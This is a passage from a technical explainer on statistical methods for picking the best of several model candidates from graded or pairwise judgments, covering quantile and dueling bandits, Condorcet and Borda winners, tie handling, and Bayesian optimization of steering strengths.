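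A tolerance makes it possible to stop, but the chosen candidate may have much worse grades than the best one. If D gets a 1 on 50.1% of its outputs, its median is 1, but with a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points it counts as near-best because its 50.2% quantile is a 5. The guarantee limits the share of outputs that would have to change, but it doesn't limit how many grades the team might lose.

Coarse grades also produce many ties. Sixteen candidates have at most five different medians, so at least four must share one. Several candidates may tie for the highest quantile, and the team would then need another measure to choose between them.

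### Why regret can grow without limit

D and E also show why quantiles are troublesome when the judgments come from live users and every poor choice counts. Szörényi and colleagues call an outcome good if it is at least as high as the highest τ-quantile among the candidates. They define a candidate's regret as the highest share of good outcomes any candidate has, minus that candidate's own share.

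Suppose the team compares medians, and D gets a 1 on 49.9% of its outputs and a 5 on the rest, while E always gets a 4. D's median is 5, so only a 5 counts as good, and each use of E yields 0.501 fewer good outcomes on average than using D. If D instead gets a 1 on 50.1% of its outputs, the best median is E's 4. E's outcomes are then always good, and each use of D yields 0.501 fewer good outcomes on average than using E.

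Telling 49.9% from 50.1% takes several hundred thousand judgments, and shares closer to half take even more. For a trial of any length, there are two such versions of D that it can't tell apart, and in at least one of them the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With averages, choosing the wrong candidate adds little regret when the two are too close to tell apart, so the worst-case regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T.

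A weaker guarantee is possible if the team changes what it counts as good. Szörényi and colleagues count an outcome as good if it is at least as high as the best quantile at some level even slightly above τ. If D gets a 1 exactly half the time, only a 5 is good under this definition, and D is the better choice. The regret of their method *QUCB* then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds for any fixed set of candidates. But the method may take longer to learn which outcomes are good when a candidate's share is closer to the deciding level, so there is still no useful bound that covers every set of candidates.

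### Win rates without direct comparisons

The chance of outranking also depends only on order, and a team can estimate it without showing anyone two outputs side by side. Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2018), in *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback*, use the formula

P(i beats j) = Σₖ Pᵢ(k) × (share of j's outputs graded k or lower − Pⱼ(k)/2),

where Pᵢ(k) is the share of candidate i's outputs with grade k. Subtracting half of Pⱼ(k) makes a tie count as half a win. For A against B, the formula gives the 67.5% from before. With 100 grades of each, the standard error is about three points.

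One could instead grade one output from each candidate, record which grade is higher and break ties at random. Any method for comparisons could then use the results, but measuring A's win rate equally well would take about 2.2 times as many grades. This method wastes even more grades with 16 candidates, because the formula compares each grade with those of all 15 rivals. Splitting 1,600 grades evenly gives 100 per candidate, which the formula can use to estimate all 120 win rates, whereas 1,600 direct comparisons provide only about 13 per pair. Direct comparisons may still reveal differences between two outputs that would both get a 5.

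The candidate that beats every other one more than half the time is the *Condorcet winner*. To find it, Xu and colleagues use a form of Thompson sampling:

1. Grade a few outputs from every candidate.
2. Draw a plausible distribution of grades for each candidate, based on its grades so far.
3. Calculate all the win rates from these draws. If no candidate beats all the others, draw again.
4. Otherwise, grade another output from the candidate that does, and return to step 2.

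The method's regret provably grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and on some problems it is provably far smaller than any method that turns grades into comparisons can achieve. In the experiments, the candidates were ways of ranking search results, and each judgment was a relevance grade, from 1 to 5 in one dataset and from 1 to 3 in the other. The method had lower regret than all four methods for direct comparisons, with both 5 and 15 candidates.

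There may be no Condorcet winner even when grades are consistent. Suppose X always gets a 3, Y gets a 1 on 40% of its outputs and a 4 on the rest, and Z gets a 2 on 60% of its outputs and a 5 on the rest. Y beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats Y 64% of the time. The team can then choose the *Borda winner*, which has the highest average win rate against the others and is Z in this example, with 52%.

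Finding the Borda winner can require many judgments of a weak candidate. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, one candidate always gets a 3 and another gets a 2 or a 4 equally often, so each beats the other half the time. The choice between them depends on a weaker third candidate, which the first beats 75% of the time and the second 67.5%. Thompson sampling soon stops grading the weak candidate and may never measure this difference well. Xu and colleagues therefore propose *Borda-UCB*, which keeps grading every candidate. Its regret grows in proportion to 1/gap² instead of the usual 1/gap, and they prove that this is unavoidable on some problems.

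They argue that win rates can reveal differences that quantiles miss. In their example, one medicine has severe side effects in 0.2% of patients and moderate ones in 0.3%, and another has these rates reversed. The medicines' quantiles differ only between 0.2% and 0.3%, but the first medicine has the higher win rate.

But that win rate is only 50.00025%. By the power calculation used for harm rates, detecting such a small lead would take about three billion patients per medicine, while comparing the rates of severe side effects directly would take about 39,000. A safety team concerned about rare disasters should therefore count them with a fixed cut-off instead of relying on win rates.

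### Yes-or-no answers

Choosing by quantile is still possible even if each judgment is a single yes or no. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) studies the case where each judgment reveals only whether an outcome is at or below a threshold, which the algorithm can change between judgments.

The method finds a candidate's median grade with a noisy binary search. A judge first says whether each of several outputs deserves a 3 or lower. If clearly more than half do, the median is at most 3, and the judge next says whether new outputs deserve a 2 or lower. With five grades, the search needs at most three of the four cut-offs. The method repeats the search with increasing precision and drops candidates whose upper limits are too low.

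If judges find a five-point scale difficult, the team could prepare 100 reference replies, ordered from worst to best, and ask only whether an output is better than a given reference. A binary search would need about seven comparisons to place each output.

Lau and Scarlett prove that their method for quantiles needs a number of questions within logarithmic factors of what some problems require even when the learner sees complete scores. This is possible because a quantile depends only on how many outputs fall on each side of a threshold, whereas an average also depends on how far they fall from it. For existing one-bit methods that use averages, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the width of the scale, while Lau and Scarlett's bound on the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the width.

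But if a judge can give a full grade just as easily, the team should ask for one, since it gives the answers for all four cut-offs. Lau and Scarlett's bound also has no explicit constant, so the team can't use it to tell whether 1,600 answers would be enough. Problems with a gap of zero, such as D against E, remain unsolvable.

### Which guarantees carry over

If the team insists on using the average but doesn't know what number to assign each grade, it generally loses all the guarantees, unless one candidate leads at every cut-off. The table shows how the three alternatives to the average affect the guarantees. "Kept" means a guarantee for numerical scores also holds for the new measure, and "changed target" means it holds only for a looser or redefined goal.

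| Guarantee | Pass rate at a fixed cut-off | Quantile | Win rate from grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | Kept | Changed target: near-best, unless the gap is positive | Changed target: the Borda winner if there is no Condorcet winner |
| Stopping | Kept | Changed target: certain only with a tolerance | Kept if there is a single winner |
| Regret | Kept | Lost in the worst case; changed target for a fixed set of candidates | Kept for the Condorcet winner; larger for the Borda winner |
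| Size of improvement | Kept, as a difference in pass rates | Lost | Changed target: how often a candidate gets the higher grade, not by how much |

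## What changes when judges compare two outputs?

In a *dueling bandit* problem, each judgment compares two candidates, and the team learns only which one won. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims named the problem in 2009 while studying search engines, where clicks can show which of two rankings a user prefers but not how good either one is. With 16 candidates, an ordinary bandit problem has 16 unknown averages, while a dueling bandit problem has 120 unknown win rates, one for each pair.

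In a table of pairwise win rates, the best candidate can mean either the Condorcet winner, which beats every rival more than half the time, or the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate. The two can differ, but they are always the same under the Bradley-Terry model, because a candidate with a higher quality score does better against every opponent.

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme example. Candidate c beats everyone 51% of the time. Candidate b loses to c by 49 to 51 but always beats the rest. With 16 candidates, and the other 14 level with one another, the table looks like this:

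| | Against b | Against c | Against each of the other 14 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | – | 49% | 100% | 96.6% |
| c | 51% | – | 51% | 51.0% |
| Each of the other 14 | 0% | 49% | 50% | 46.6% |

The Condorcet winner is c and the Borda winner is b. If the team compares every pair equally often and fits a Bradley-Terry model anyway, the model ranks the candidates by their total wins and so picks b.

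### What it costs to find each winner

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, prove a lower bound for finding the Condorcet winner. If all comparisons cost the same, any method that errs with probability at most δ needs an average of at least

ln(1/(4δ)) × Σ 1/d(pₘ, ½)

comparisons. The sum runs over every candidate m except the winner, and pₘ is m's win rate against its strongest opponent. As in the bound for Track-and-Stop, d is the average evidence from one judgment.

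The strongest opponent of b is c, and d(0.49, 0.50) is only 0.0002. At δ = 5%, the logarithm is 1.61, so separating b from c takes at least 1.61/0.0002, or about 8,000 comparisons. The other 14 candidates always lose to b, so ruling them out adds only about 32 comparisons. If the team spent its whole budget of 1,600 comparisons on b against c, c would come out ahead about 79% of the time.

Finding b takes far fewer comparisons. To estimate a candidate's average win rate, the team can compare it with randomly chosen opponents, recording a 1 for each win and a 0 for each loss. These are ordinary pass-or-fail results, so sequential halving, LUCB and the other earlier methods apply. The opponents must still come from all 16 candidates after some have dropped out, or the average will measure something different. With 25 such comparisons for each candidate, 400 in all, Hoeffding's inequality shows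 that the chance of a given rival's observed average overtaking b's is at most exp(−25 × gap²), where the gap is the difference between their true averages. This limit is 0.6% for c and 0.2% for each of the other 14, so the team has at least a 96% chance of picking b.

As with grades, finding the Borda winner takes many judgments if the two leading candidates differ only in their results against one opponent. If the first beats that opponent 75% of the time and the second 55%, their average win rates differ by only 1.3 points. Detecting this difference would take about 225 times as many comparisons with random opponents as with that one opponent. Jamieson and colleagues found in web-search data that a few well-chosen opponents were often enough to show which of two candidates had the higher average, and they designed an elimination method that looks for such opponents. They also prove that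 without this structure, no method can do much better than choosing opponents at random.

### Should b or c win?

The argument for c is majority rule, since b loses to c when judges compare the two. The Borda winner also depends on which other candidates are in the trial. With only b and c, c would have the higher average, 51% to 49%. Adding one weak candidate would raise b's average to 74.5% and leave c's at 51%. It seems odd for the choice between two good system prompts to depend on a bad one that nobody intends to use.

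Jamieson and colleagues favour b because it is far better than almost everyone, while c has only a marginal advantage over each opponent. They also point out that b's position is more robust to errors. If c's true win rate against any one opponent were 49% instead of 51%, it would no longer be the Condorcet winner, but b's average would hardly change.

The exact win rates above would arise if the other 14 candidates always deserved a 3, b always deserved a 4, and c deserved a 5 on 51% of its outputs and a 1 on the rest. If a 1 is a dangerous reply, c is a terrible choice, but if all five grades are safe and only a 5 solves the user's problem, c may be the better choice. The same table could also arise if 51% of judges ranked c first and 49% ranked it last.

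b seems the better choice for most safety decisions, especially if one of the 14 is the current model, since b always improves on it and c improves on it only about half the time. A team that worries about irrelevant candidates can choose a set of opponents in advance, such as the current model and one or two serious alternatives, and average over only those.

### Track-and-Stop with comparisons

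Gharat and colleagues also adapt Track-and-Stop to comparisons whose prices differ, for example because one model costs more to run. Their method, DCTAS, assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. It works as follows:

1. Compare every pair once.
2. If any pair has had fewer than √t comparisons by round t, compare the pair that has had the fewest.
3. Otherwise, use the win rates so far to find the opponent that provides the most evidence per dollar against each apparently inferior candidate. Calculate the spending on these pairs that would make the evidence against every inferior candidate grow equally fast, and compare the pair that is furthest behind its share.
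4. Stop when the evidence that each rival loses to someone exceeds the corresponding evidence about the leader by a set threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In one simulation, candidate 1 wins 63% of its comparisons with candidate 2 and 65% of those with candidate 3, and candidate 2 wins 60% of its comparisons with candidate 3. Running candidate 1 costs four units, and running either of the others costs one. Candidate 3 loses more often to candidate 1 than to candidate 2, but comparing it with candidate 1 costs five units and yields 0.0091 of evidence per unit, while comparing it with candidate 2 costs two units and yields 0.0101 per unit. The ideal split therefore never compares candidates 1 and 3. It gives 63% of the comparisons to candidates 2 and 3, and 37% to candidates 1 and 2.

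The researchers then simulated comparisons from tables of real win rates, which came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁰ and measured the average cost of finding the best model:

| Task | Ignoring prices | DCTAS | DCTAS with a simpler stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 2,931 | 2,823 | 1,461 |
| Text to text | 22.8 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
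| Vision | 78.9 | 77.0 | 42.6 |
| Search | 1,079 | 1,015 | 973 |

Taking prices into account saved only 2–6%, while changing the stopping rule saved 4–48%. The simpler rule stops once a confidence interval for the leader's win rate against each rival lies above 50%. Reaching that point could take a very long time in the example of b and c, because DCTAS would use b to rule out the 14 weak candidates and rarely compare them with c.

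The cost of a DCTAS run approaches the lower bound as δ approaches zero, but the method is a poor fit for a budget of 1,600 comparisons. With 120 pairs, step 2 determines nearly all of the first 14,000 comparisons, so the team would use its whole budget comparing every pair about equally often. The stopping threshold at δ = 5% is about 200, so separating b from c would take more than a million comparisons instead of 8,000. Prices also matter little if the candidates are 16 versions of one model and the main expense is the judge's time.

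### Cycles

Chatbot Arena's vision data contain a cycle. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more than half the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three and was still a Condorcet winner. Gharat and colleagues examined seven sets of comparisons of text, image and video models, and found cycles in four but a Condorcet winner in all seven.

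Some of these cycles may be noise. In the text-to-image data, the win rates in one cycle were 52%, 52% and 51%. A pair needs about 9,600 comparisons before an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 51% excludes 50%. With 13 comparisons per pair, as in the running example, a team should expect to see cycles even if the true win rates contain none.

Jamieson and colleagues, however, found no Condorcet winner in MSLR-WEB10k, a web-search dataset. A method that assumes one exists has no guarantee in such a case and may never stop, so the team should set a maximum number of comparisons and decide in advance what to do if it reaches that limit. It can choose the Borda winner, which always exists, though two candidates may tie. It can also choose the *Copeland winner*, the candidate that beats the most opponents, but if the top three candidates form a cycle, each beats the same number of opponents.

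### Ruling out a candidate through its strongest opponent

To show that a candidate isn't the Condorcet winner, the team only has to find one opponent that beats it, and that opponent doesn't have to be the best candidate. In the example of b and c, ruling out all 15 inferior candidates by comparing each with c would take at least 121,000 comparisons by Gharat and colleagues' formula. Using b to rule out the 14 weak ones reduces this to about 8,000.

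But at the start the team doesn't know which opponents are strong. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, separate the cost of finding a strong opponent from the cost of confirming that it wins. Suppose that the best of 16 candidates beats each of the others 52% of the time. The others form a ring in which each loses to the next 90% of the time, and all their other comparisons are even. At δ = 5%, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two approaches compare as follows:

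| Approach | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Compare every candidate with the best one | 112,000 |
| Find a strong opponent for each candidate | 1,800 |
| Confirm that each strong opponent wins | 280 |

Their method works in rounds. It gives each remaining candidate an equal share of the comparisons and uses a quarter of that share to search for the opponent that beats it most often, using a variant of sequential halving. The search includes eliminated candidates, since they may still be good at beating a particular rival. Another quarter is used to measure how badly the candidate loses to that opponent. The remaining half is used to estimate how it does against the remaining candidates it struggles with most, which helps keep the best candidate from being dropped when it is nearly tied with one rival. The method then drops the worst eighth. If the evidence at the end isn't strong enough, it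 starts again with twice as many comparisons.

Saad and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than theirs in general, apart from logarithmic factors. In simulations with 64 candidates, their method needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch, which relies on comparisons with the best candidate. An older method that first looks for strong opponents and then verifies them was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster as the number of candidates grew to 900.

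The method offers less to a team with 16 candidates. It returns an arbitrary candidate if the budget is below about 2,700 comparisons. The proven saving also requires every inferior candidate to lose clearly to at least one other. The saving disappears for b and c, because the bound includes the comparisons needed to search all of b's opponents for the one that narrowly beats it. If the candidates follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best candidate is every other candidate's strongest opponent, so there is nothing to gain from searching for a different one.

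### Is comparing more reliable than grading?

A team can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, so it might seem that scores always carry at least as much information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that this is wrong for human judges. In each of seven experiments, they gave 100 online workers either a scoring task or a comparison task with the same items. They then converted the scores into comparisons and measured how often each kind of answer was wrong:

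| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
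| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparisons were more accurate than scores every time. The researchers conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Judging taglines is probably the closest task to judging chatbot replies, and comparing had only a small advantage there. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" for them means disagreement between workers. The times are for whole tasks, and one comparison covers two items, so part of the time saved may come from answering fewer questions.

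Each comparison also provides less information than a precise score, so comparing is better only if it is sufficiently less noisy. Shah and colleagues prove this for a model with normally distributed errors, but the upper and lower limits in their theorem differ by a factor of at least 400,000, which is too wide to show where the threshold lies. A large-sample calculation gives a better estimate. Suppose that the candidates are close in quality and that judges *do* compare by scoring both outputs in their heads, with independent errors. With only two candidates, one comparison is worth about 1.27 scores, because it covers both outputs. With 16 candidates and all pairs compared equally often, it is worth only about 0.68 scores. For comparing to be more informative than scoring with 16 candidates, the standard deviation of the error in a comparison has to be less than about 1.17 times that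 of a score, whereas mental scoring would make it 1.41 times.

Recent studies also favour comparisons, with some exceptions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated paintings and also compared them. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion, and the difference tended to be largest for vague criteria. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that model judges also disagree much less about which answer is better than about what score each deserves, if the team balances the order in which they see the answers.

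*PersEvalBench* (2026) had five model judges assess 403 pairs of replies, in which only one reply used a user's personal history appropriately. Comparisons picked the right reply 89.0% of the time and the wrong one 11%. Grades from 1 to 5 put the right reply ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and put the wrong reply ahead in about 1%. Ties account for much of the gap in accuracy. If a coin flip decided them, grading would be right about 81% of the time.

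Forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner when the two outputs barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models often reversed their choice between two answers when asked again, including on questions where their average scores for the two were almost the same. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive or wordy style swayed model judges more easily when they compared answers than when they scored them. Before committing its budget, a team could have its own judges both grade and compare the same few dozen pairs, including some where experts already know the answer, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

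Judges could also pick the best of several outputs. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) shows how to use any method for pairs in this setting, by showing judges several outputs that all come from just two candidates. Under the paper's model of how judges choose, a candidate that wins 60% of paired comparisons has one of its outputs picked only 56.7% of the time when judges see four. Detecting the difference then takes about 2.25 times as many judgments, each with four outputs to read instead of two.

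### Ties

Ties are common when people compare chatbots. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties, and in another 17.0% the voter judged both answers bad. Model judges may call ties less often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single questions, even though ties included pairs where both answers were poor.

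Suppose A beats B in 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 50%. Counting a tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 55%. Ignoring ties gives 60%, but from half as many results. Both conventions need almost the same number of comparisons to show that A is ahead. Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier note that flipping a coin for each tie gives the same average as half a win. But the flips add noise, doubling the number of comparisons needed, so a team should avoid them unless its method accepts only wins and losses.

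Whether ties count as half a win or are dropped never changes which of two candidates is ahead, so it can't change the Condorcet winner, but it can change the Borda winner because it changes win rates. For example, a candidate that wins 10% of its comparisons with an opponent and ties the rest has a win rate against that opponent of 55% if ties count as half a win and 100% if they are dropped.

A tie also may not mean that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ignoring ties when updating models' ratings made predictions of later results 1–3% more accurate on three datasets. Some ties may occur because a question is so easy that any model answers it well. A safety team that sees many ties should check whether its test cases are too easy, or too hard for every candidate.

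### When every candidate is unsafe

Suppose all 16 candidates give working instructions for a weapon when asked, and some format them better than others. The comparisons will still produce a winner. Win rates depend only on differences in quality, so they would stay the same if every candidate became equally worse. More comparisons among the same candidates can't reveal that all of them are unsafe.

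One remedy is to let judges answer "both are bad", which adds an absolute standard to each comparison. But that standard can drift. "Both are bad" votes became more common over the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* covers. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the website, the paper attributes the rest of the rise to the judges. If a safety team's judges become stricter in the same way, its candidates could seem to get worse when they haven't changed.

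The team can also grade a fresh random sample of the winner's outputs for harm. If judges find no harmful output among 100, the team can be 95% confident that the harm rate on that kind of prompt is below about 3%. Grading those 100 outputs uses one sixteenth of the running example's budget.

Comparisons also don't show what is wrong with the losing reply. A vote against a reply that complies with a dangerous request looks the same as a vote against one that refuses a harmless request. Comparisons don't show how much better the winner is, either. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other, because people find it hard to put a number on quality directly. But when a reply is harmful, how much the user would pay may have little to do with the damage to others.

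### Mixing grades and comparisons

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, let the algorithm choose at each step whether to have one candidate graded or two compared. They assume that both kinds of answer depend on the same hidden quality. A grade gives information about one candidate's quality and a comparison about the difference between two, so the algorithm can use both to estimate all the qualities. It then calculates which mix of questions would most reduce the largest uncertainty about the leading candidate's advantage over a rival, and chooses the question whose count is furthest below its share of that mix. It stops when the leader is ahead under every set of qualities that is still plausible.

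In simulations with between 3 and 13 candidates, combining grades and comparisons took fewer questions than using either alone. When one kind of question cost up to three times as much as the other, a second version of the method used more of the cheaper kind and reduced the total cost. Zeng and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that matched its assumptions, and they warn that its guarantees may fail if grades and comparisons reflect different preferences. This could easily happen in safety work, where a judge may grade strictly for harm but prefer the more helpful reply when comparing two. Both questions should therefore use the same criterion, such as "which reply is less likely to cause harm?"

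A simpler mix would be to grade outputs from all 16 candidates, drop those that are unsafe or far behind, and then compare the last two or three directly. Grades are more useful at the start, when there are many candidates and some may fail an absolute standard. By the end, there are few pairs left to compare and the finalists may all get the same grades, so comparisons become more useful.

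## How can judgments of one candidate inform the choice among similar ones?

Most of the methods so far treat candidates as unrelated, so a judgment of one candidate leaves the estimates for the others unchanged. But the candidates are often versions of a single intervention. In *steering*, a team adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it flatter users less. The team has to choose which layer to add the vector at and what number to multiply it by, called the strength. The 16 candidates in the running example could be four strengths at each of four layers. If a strength of 2 works well at some layer, 2.5 probably does too, so grades of one setting are evidence about the other.

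*Bayesian optimization* uses this evidence. It fits a probability model to the results so far, chooses the next setting to judge based on that model, updates the model and repeats.

### Sharing evidence with a Gaussian process

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives the quality of every setting a normal distribution and makes the qualities of nearby settings correlated. A formula called a *kernel* determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. For two strengths x and x′ at the same layer, the *squared-exponential* kernel gives a covariance of

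k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s is the standard deviation of a setting's quality before any judgments, and the *length scale* ℓ determines how far apart two settings can be and still behave alike. Layers and strengths can have different length scales.

Suppose the team expects an average quality of m and then measures setting x₁, getting an average grade of y with sampling variance v. Its updated estimate for any setting x has

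mean m + (y − m) × k(x, x₁) / (s² + v) and variance s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + v).

With several measured settings, k(x, x₁) becomes a list of covariances and s² + v becomes a matrix, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

For example, suppose the team expects an average grade of 3.0 at every strength, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length scale of 1.5. Raters then give 25 outputs at strength 1 an average grade of 3.6. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 1, v is 1/25 = 0.04, and the estimates become:

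| Strength | Correlation with strength 1 | Estimated quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.52 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 3.21 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 3.07 | 0.50 |

The estimate for strength 2 has risen by 0.41, although nobody has graded that strength. However, the 25 grades of strength 1 reduce the uncertainty about strength 2 only as much as five grades of strength 2 would. Even unlimited grades of strength 1 would reduce it only as much as about seven grades of strength 2. Evidence from both sides helps much more, since knowing the exact values for strengths 1 and 3 would be equivalent to about 40 grades of strength 2. Sharing evidence therefore helps most when a team has many closely spaced settings and few judgments of each.

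### Choosing the next setting

An *acquisition rule* decides what to judge next. *Expected improvement* favours settings that may be much better than the best one so far. If f* is the quality of the best setting so far, and a setting has estimated quality μ and standard deviation σ, its expected improvement is

(μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. A setting scores well if its estimate is high or very uncertain.

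The *knowledge gradient*, which Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik introduced in 2008, asks how much the team's final choice would improve if it bought one more batch of judgments. A batch at setting x would change the estimate for each setting i by cᵢ × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable and cᵢ is the current covariance between i and x divided by √(σₓ² + v). The knowledge gradient of x is then

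E[maxᵢ (μᵢ + cᵢ Z)] − maxᵢ μᵢ,

which is the expected increase in the highest estimate. With f* set to 3.52 and another batch of 25 grades to spend, the two rules give:

| Strength to judge next | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

Expected improvement is highest for strength 2. The knowledge gradient is highest for strength 3, because a good result there would also raise the estimate for strength 2. The two rules differ most in the value they give to judging strength 1 again. Expected improvement treats f* as fixed and depends only on the chance that strength 1 is better than its current estimate. But the team would already choose strength 1, and more grades of it would almost never change that choice, so its knowledge gradient is close to zero.

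### Searching for a steering setting

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the layer and strength that best induced each of 20 traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three language models. Each search ran 50 trials and could combine any layer with any of nine strengths, which gave about 700 possible settings in the largest model. In each trial, the steered model answered 100 questions, and a model judge scored every answer for the trait and for coherence. The researchers used a *tree-structured Parzen estimator* rather than a Gaussian process. This estimator divides past trials into good and poor ones and looks for settings that resemble the good ones.

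On Gemma 3 27B, this search took about 15 trials on average to beat a 39-trial grid covering every fifth layer at three strengths. The best layer ranged from 28 to 49 depending on the trait, so a team that always steers at one layer could wrongly conclude that some vectors don't work.

The researchers then narrowed the search without using any more judgments. To build each vector, they had recorded the model's activations under prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. They measured how consistently the differences between these two sets of activations pointed in the same direction at each layer, and searched only the 15 most consistent layers. Across the three models, this reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2 and hardly changed the best score.

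Fifty trials of 100 answers require 5,000 judgments for each trait and model. The running example's 1,600 judgments would cover 16 such trials, about the number at which the search overtook the grid. But a team can't tell during a search whether it has reached 95% of the best score. The result also depends on the judge. When three model judges scored the same answers from the grid, all three gave the same setting the highest score for only 9 of the 20 traits, although their scores largely agreed on how well each trait could be induced.

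*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best combination of several steering vectors. For safety tasks, it uses five vectors (fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness), each with a weight between −2 and 2. The search tries 50 widely spread combinations of weights, then uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement to choose 350 more. Software scores each combination by how much it raises the probability of the right answer on a few questions the model had got wrong, with heavy penalties for spoiling answers that were already right. The average improvement across nine reasoning and safety tasks and three models was 8.2%.

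Each run therefore takes 400 automated evaluations. If people did the judging, 1,600 judgments would allow only four per setting. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) asked much less of their 360 participants, who helped a Bayesian optimizer improve text summaries or the colours of photographs. The summaries had four adjustable parameters and the photographs five. Each participant gave feedback on three articles or photographs, in at most 20 rounds for each. The first four rounds used spread-out settings, so the optimizer could use the participant's answers to choose settings in at most 16 rounds.

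### Using comparisons and single grades

The formulas above assume numeric measurements with normally distributed errors. The average of 25 grades fits this assumption fairly well, but a comparison or a single grade doesn't. Averaging also requires the team to assign numbers to the grades, and the choice of numbers can determine which candidate wins. The team can avoid both problems by using the Gaussian process to describe a hidden quality f(x) and linking it to the judges' answers through a *likelihood*, a formula for the probability of each answer given f(x).

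For comparisons, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, assume that judges compare by scoring both options in their heads, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. This gives the *probit* likelihood:

P(x beats x′) = Φ((f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 σ)).

Replacing Φ with the logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolbox for tuning robots with human feedback, reports that the logistic version worked better because it gives surprising answers a higher probability. Both versions assume that all judges share one scale of quality and that their errors are equally large at every setting.

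Comparing two very similar settings provides little information. In the same example, with σ = 1 and no grades yet, if an output at strength 4 beats one at strength 1, the expected lead of strength 4 over strength 1 rises from zero to 0.22. If an output at strength 4 beats one at strength 3, the expected lead over strength 3 rises to only 0.05, because the two strengths are already likely to be nearly equal under the Gaussian process.

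For grades, the likelihood is the ordered probit model, with thresholds b₁ < b₂ < b₃ < b₄ on the hidden scale:

P(grade k at x) = Φ((bₖ − f(x))/σ) − Φ((bₖ₋₁ − f(x))/σ),

where b₀ is −∞ and b₅ is ∞. With σ = 1 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a setting of quality 0.8 gets a 5 on 24% of its outputs, a 4 on 38%, a 3 on 28%, a 2 on 9% and a 1 on 1%. Relabelling the grades has no effect, but the model assumes that the thresholds stay the same for all judges throughout the search, and that quality varies equally at every setting. Strong steering could easily violate the second assumption by improving most outputs and making a few incoherent.

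A team can combine grades and comparisons by multiplying their likelihoods. Tucker and colleagues recommend assuming a larger error for grades than for comparisons. In their simulations, adding grades to comparisons improved the search.

Neither likelihood gives an exact formula for the updated estimates, so a common solution is the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable combination of qualities and fits a normal distribution around it. The team can then choose pairs by Thompson sampling, drawing two plausible quality curves and comparing the settings at their peaks. Another rule, *expected utility of the best option*, picks the pair with the highest expected value of max(f(x), f(x′)). After the first 25 grades in the worked example, this rule would compare strengths 1 and 2. Ou and colleagues used it for comparisons and a modified version for rankings, but they had to discard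 ties and "I don't know" answers because the optimizer couldn't handle them.

### Do comparisons make the search slower?

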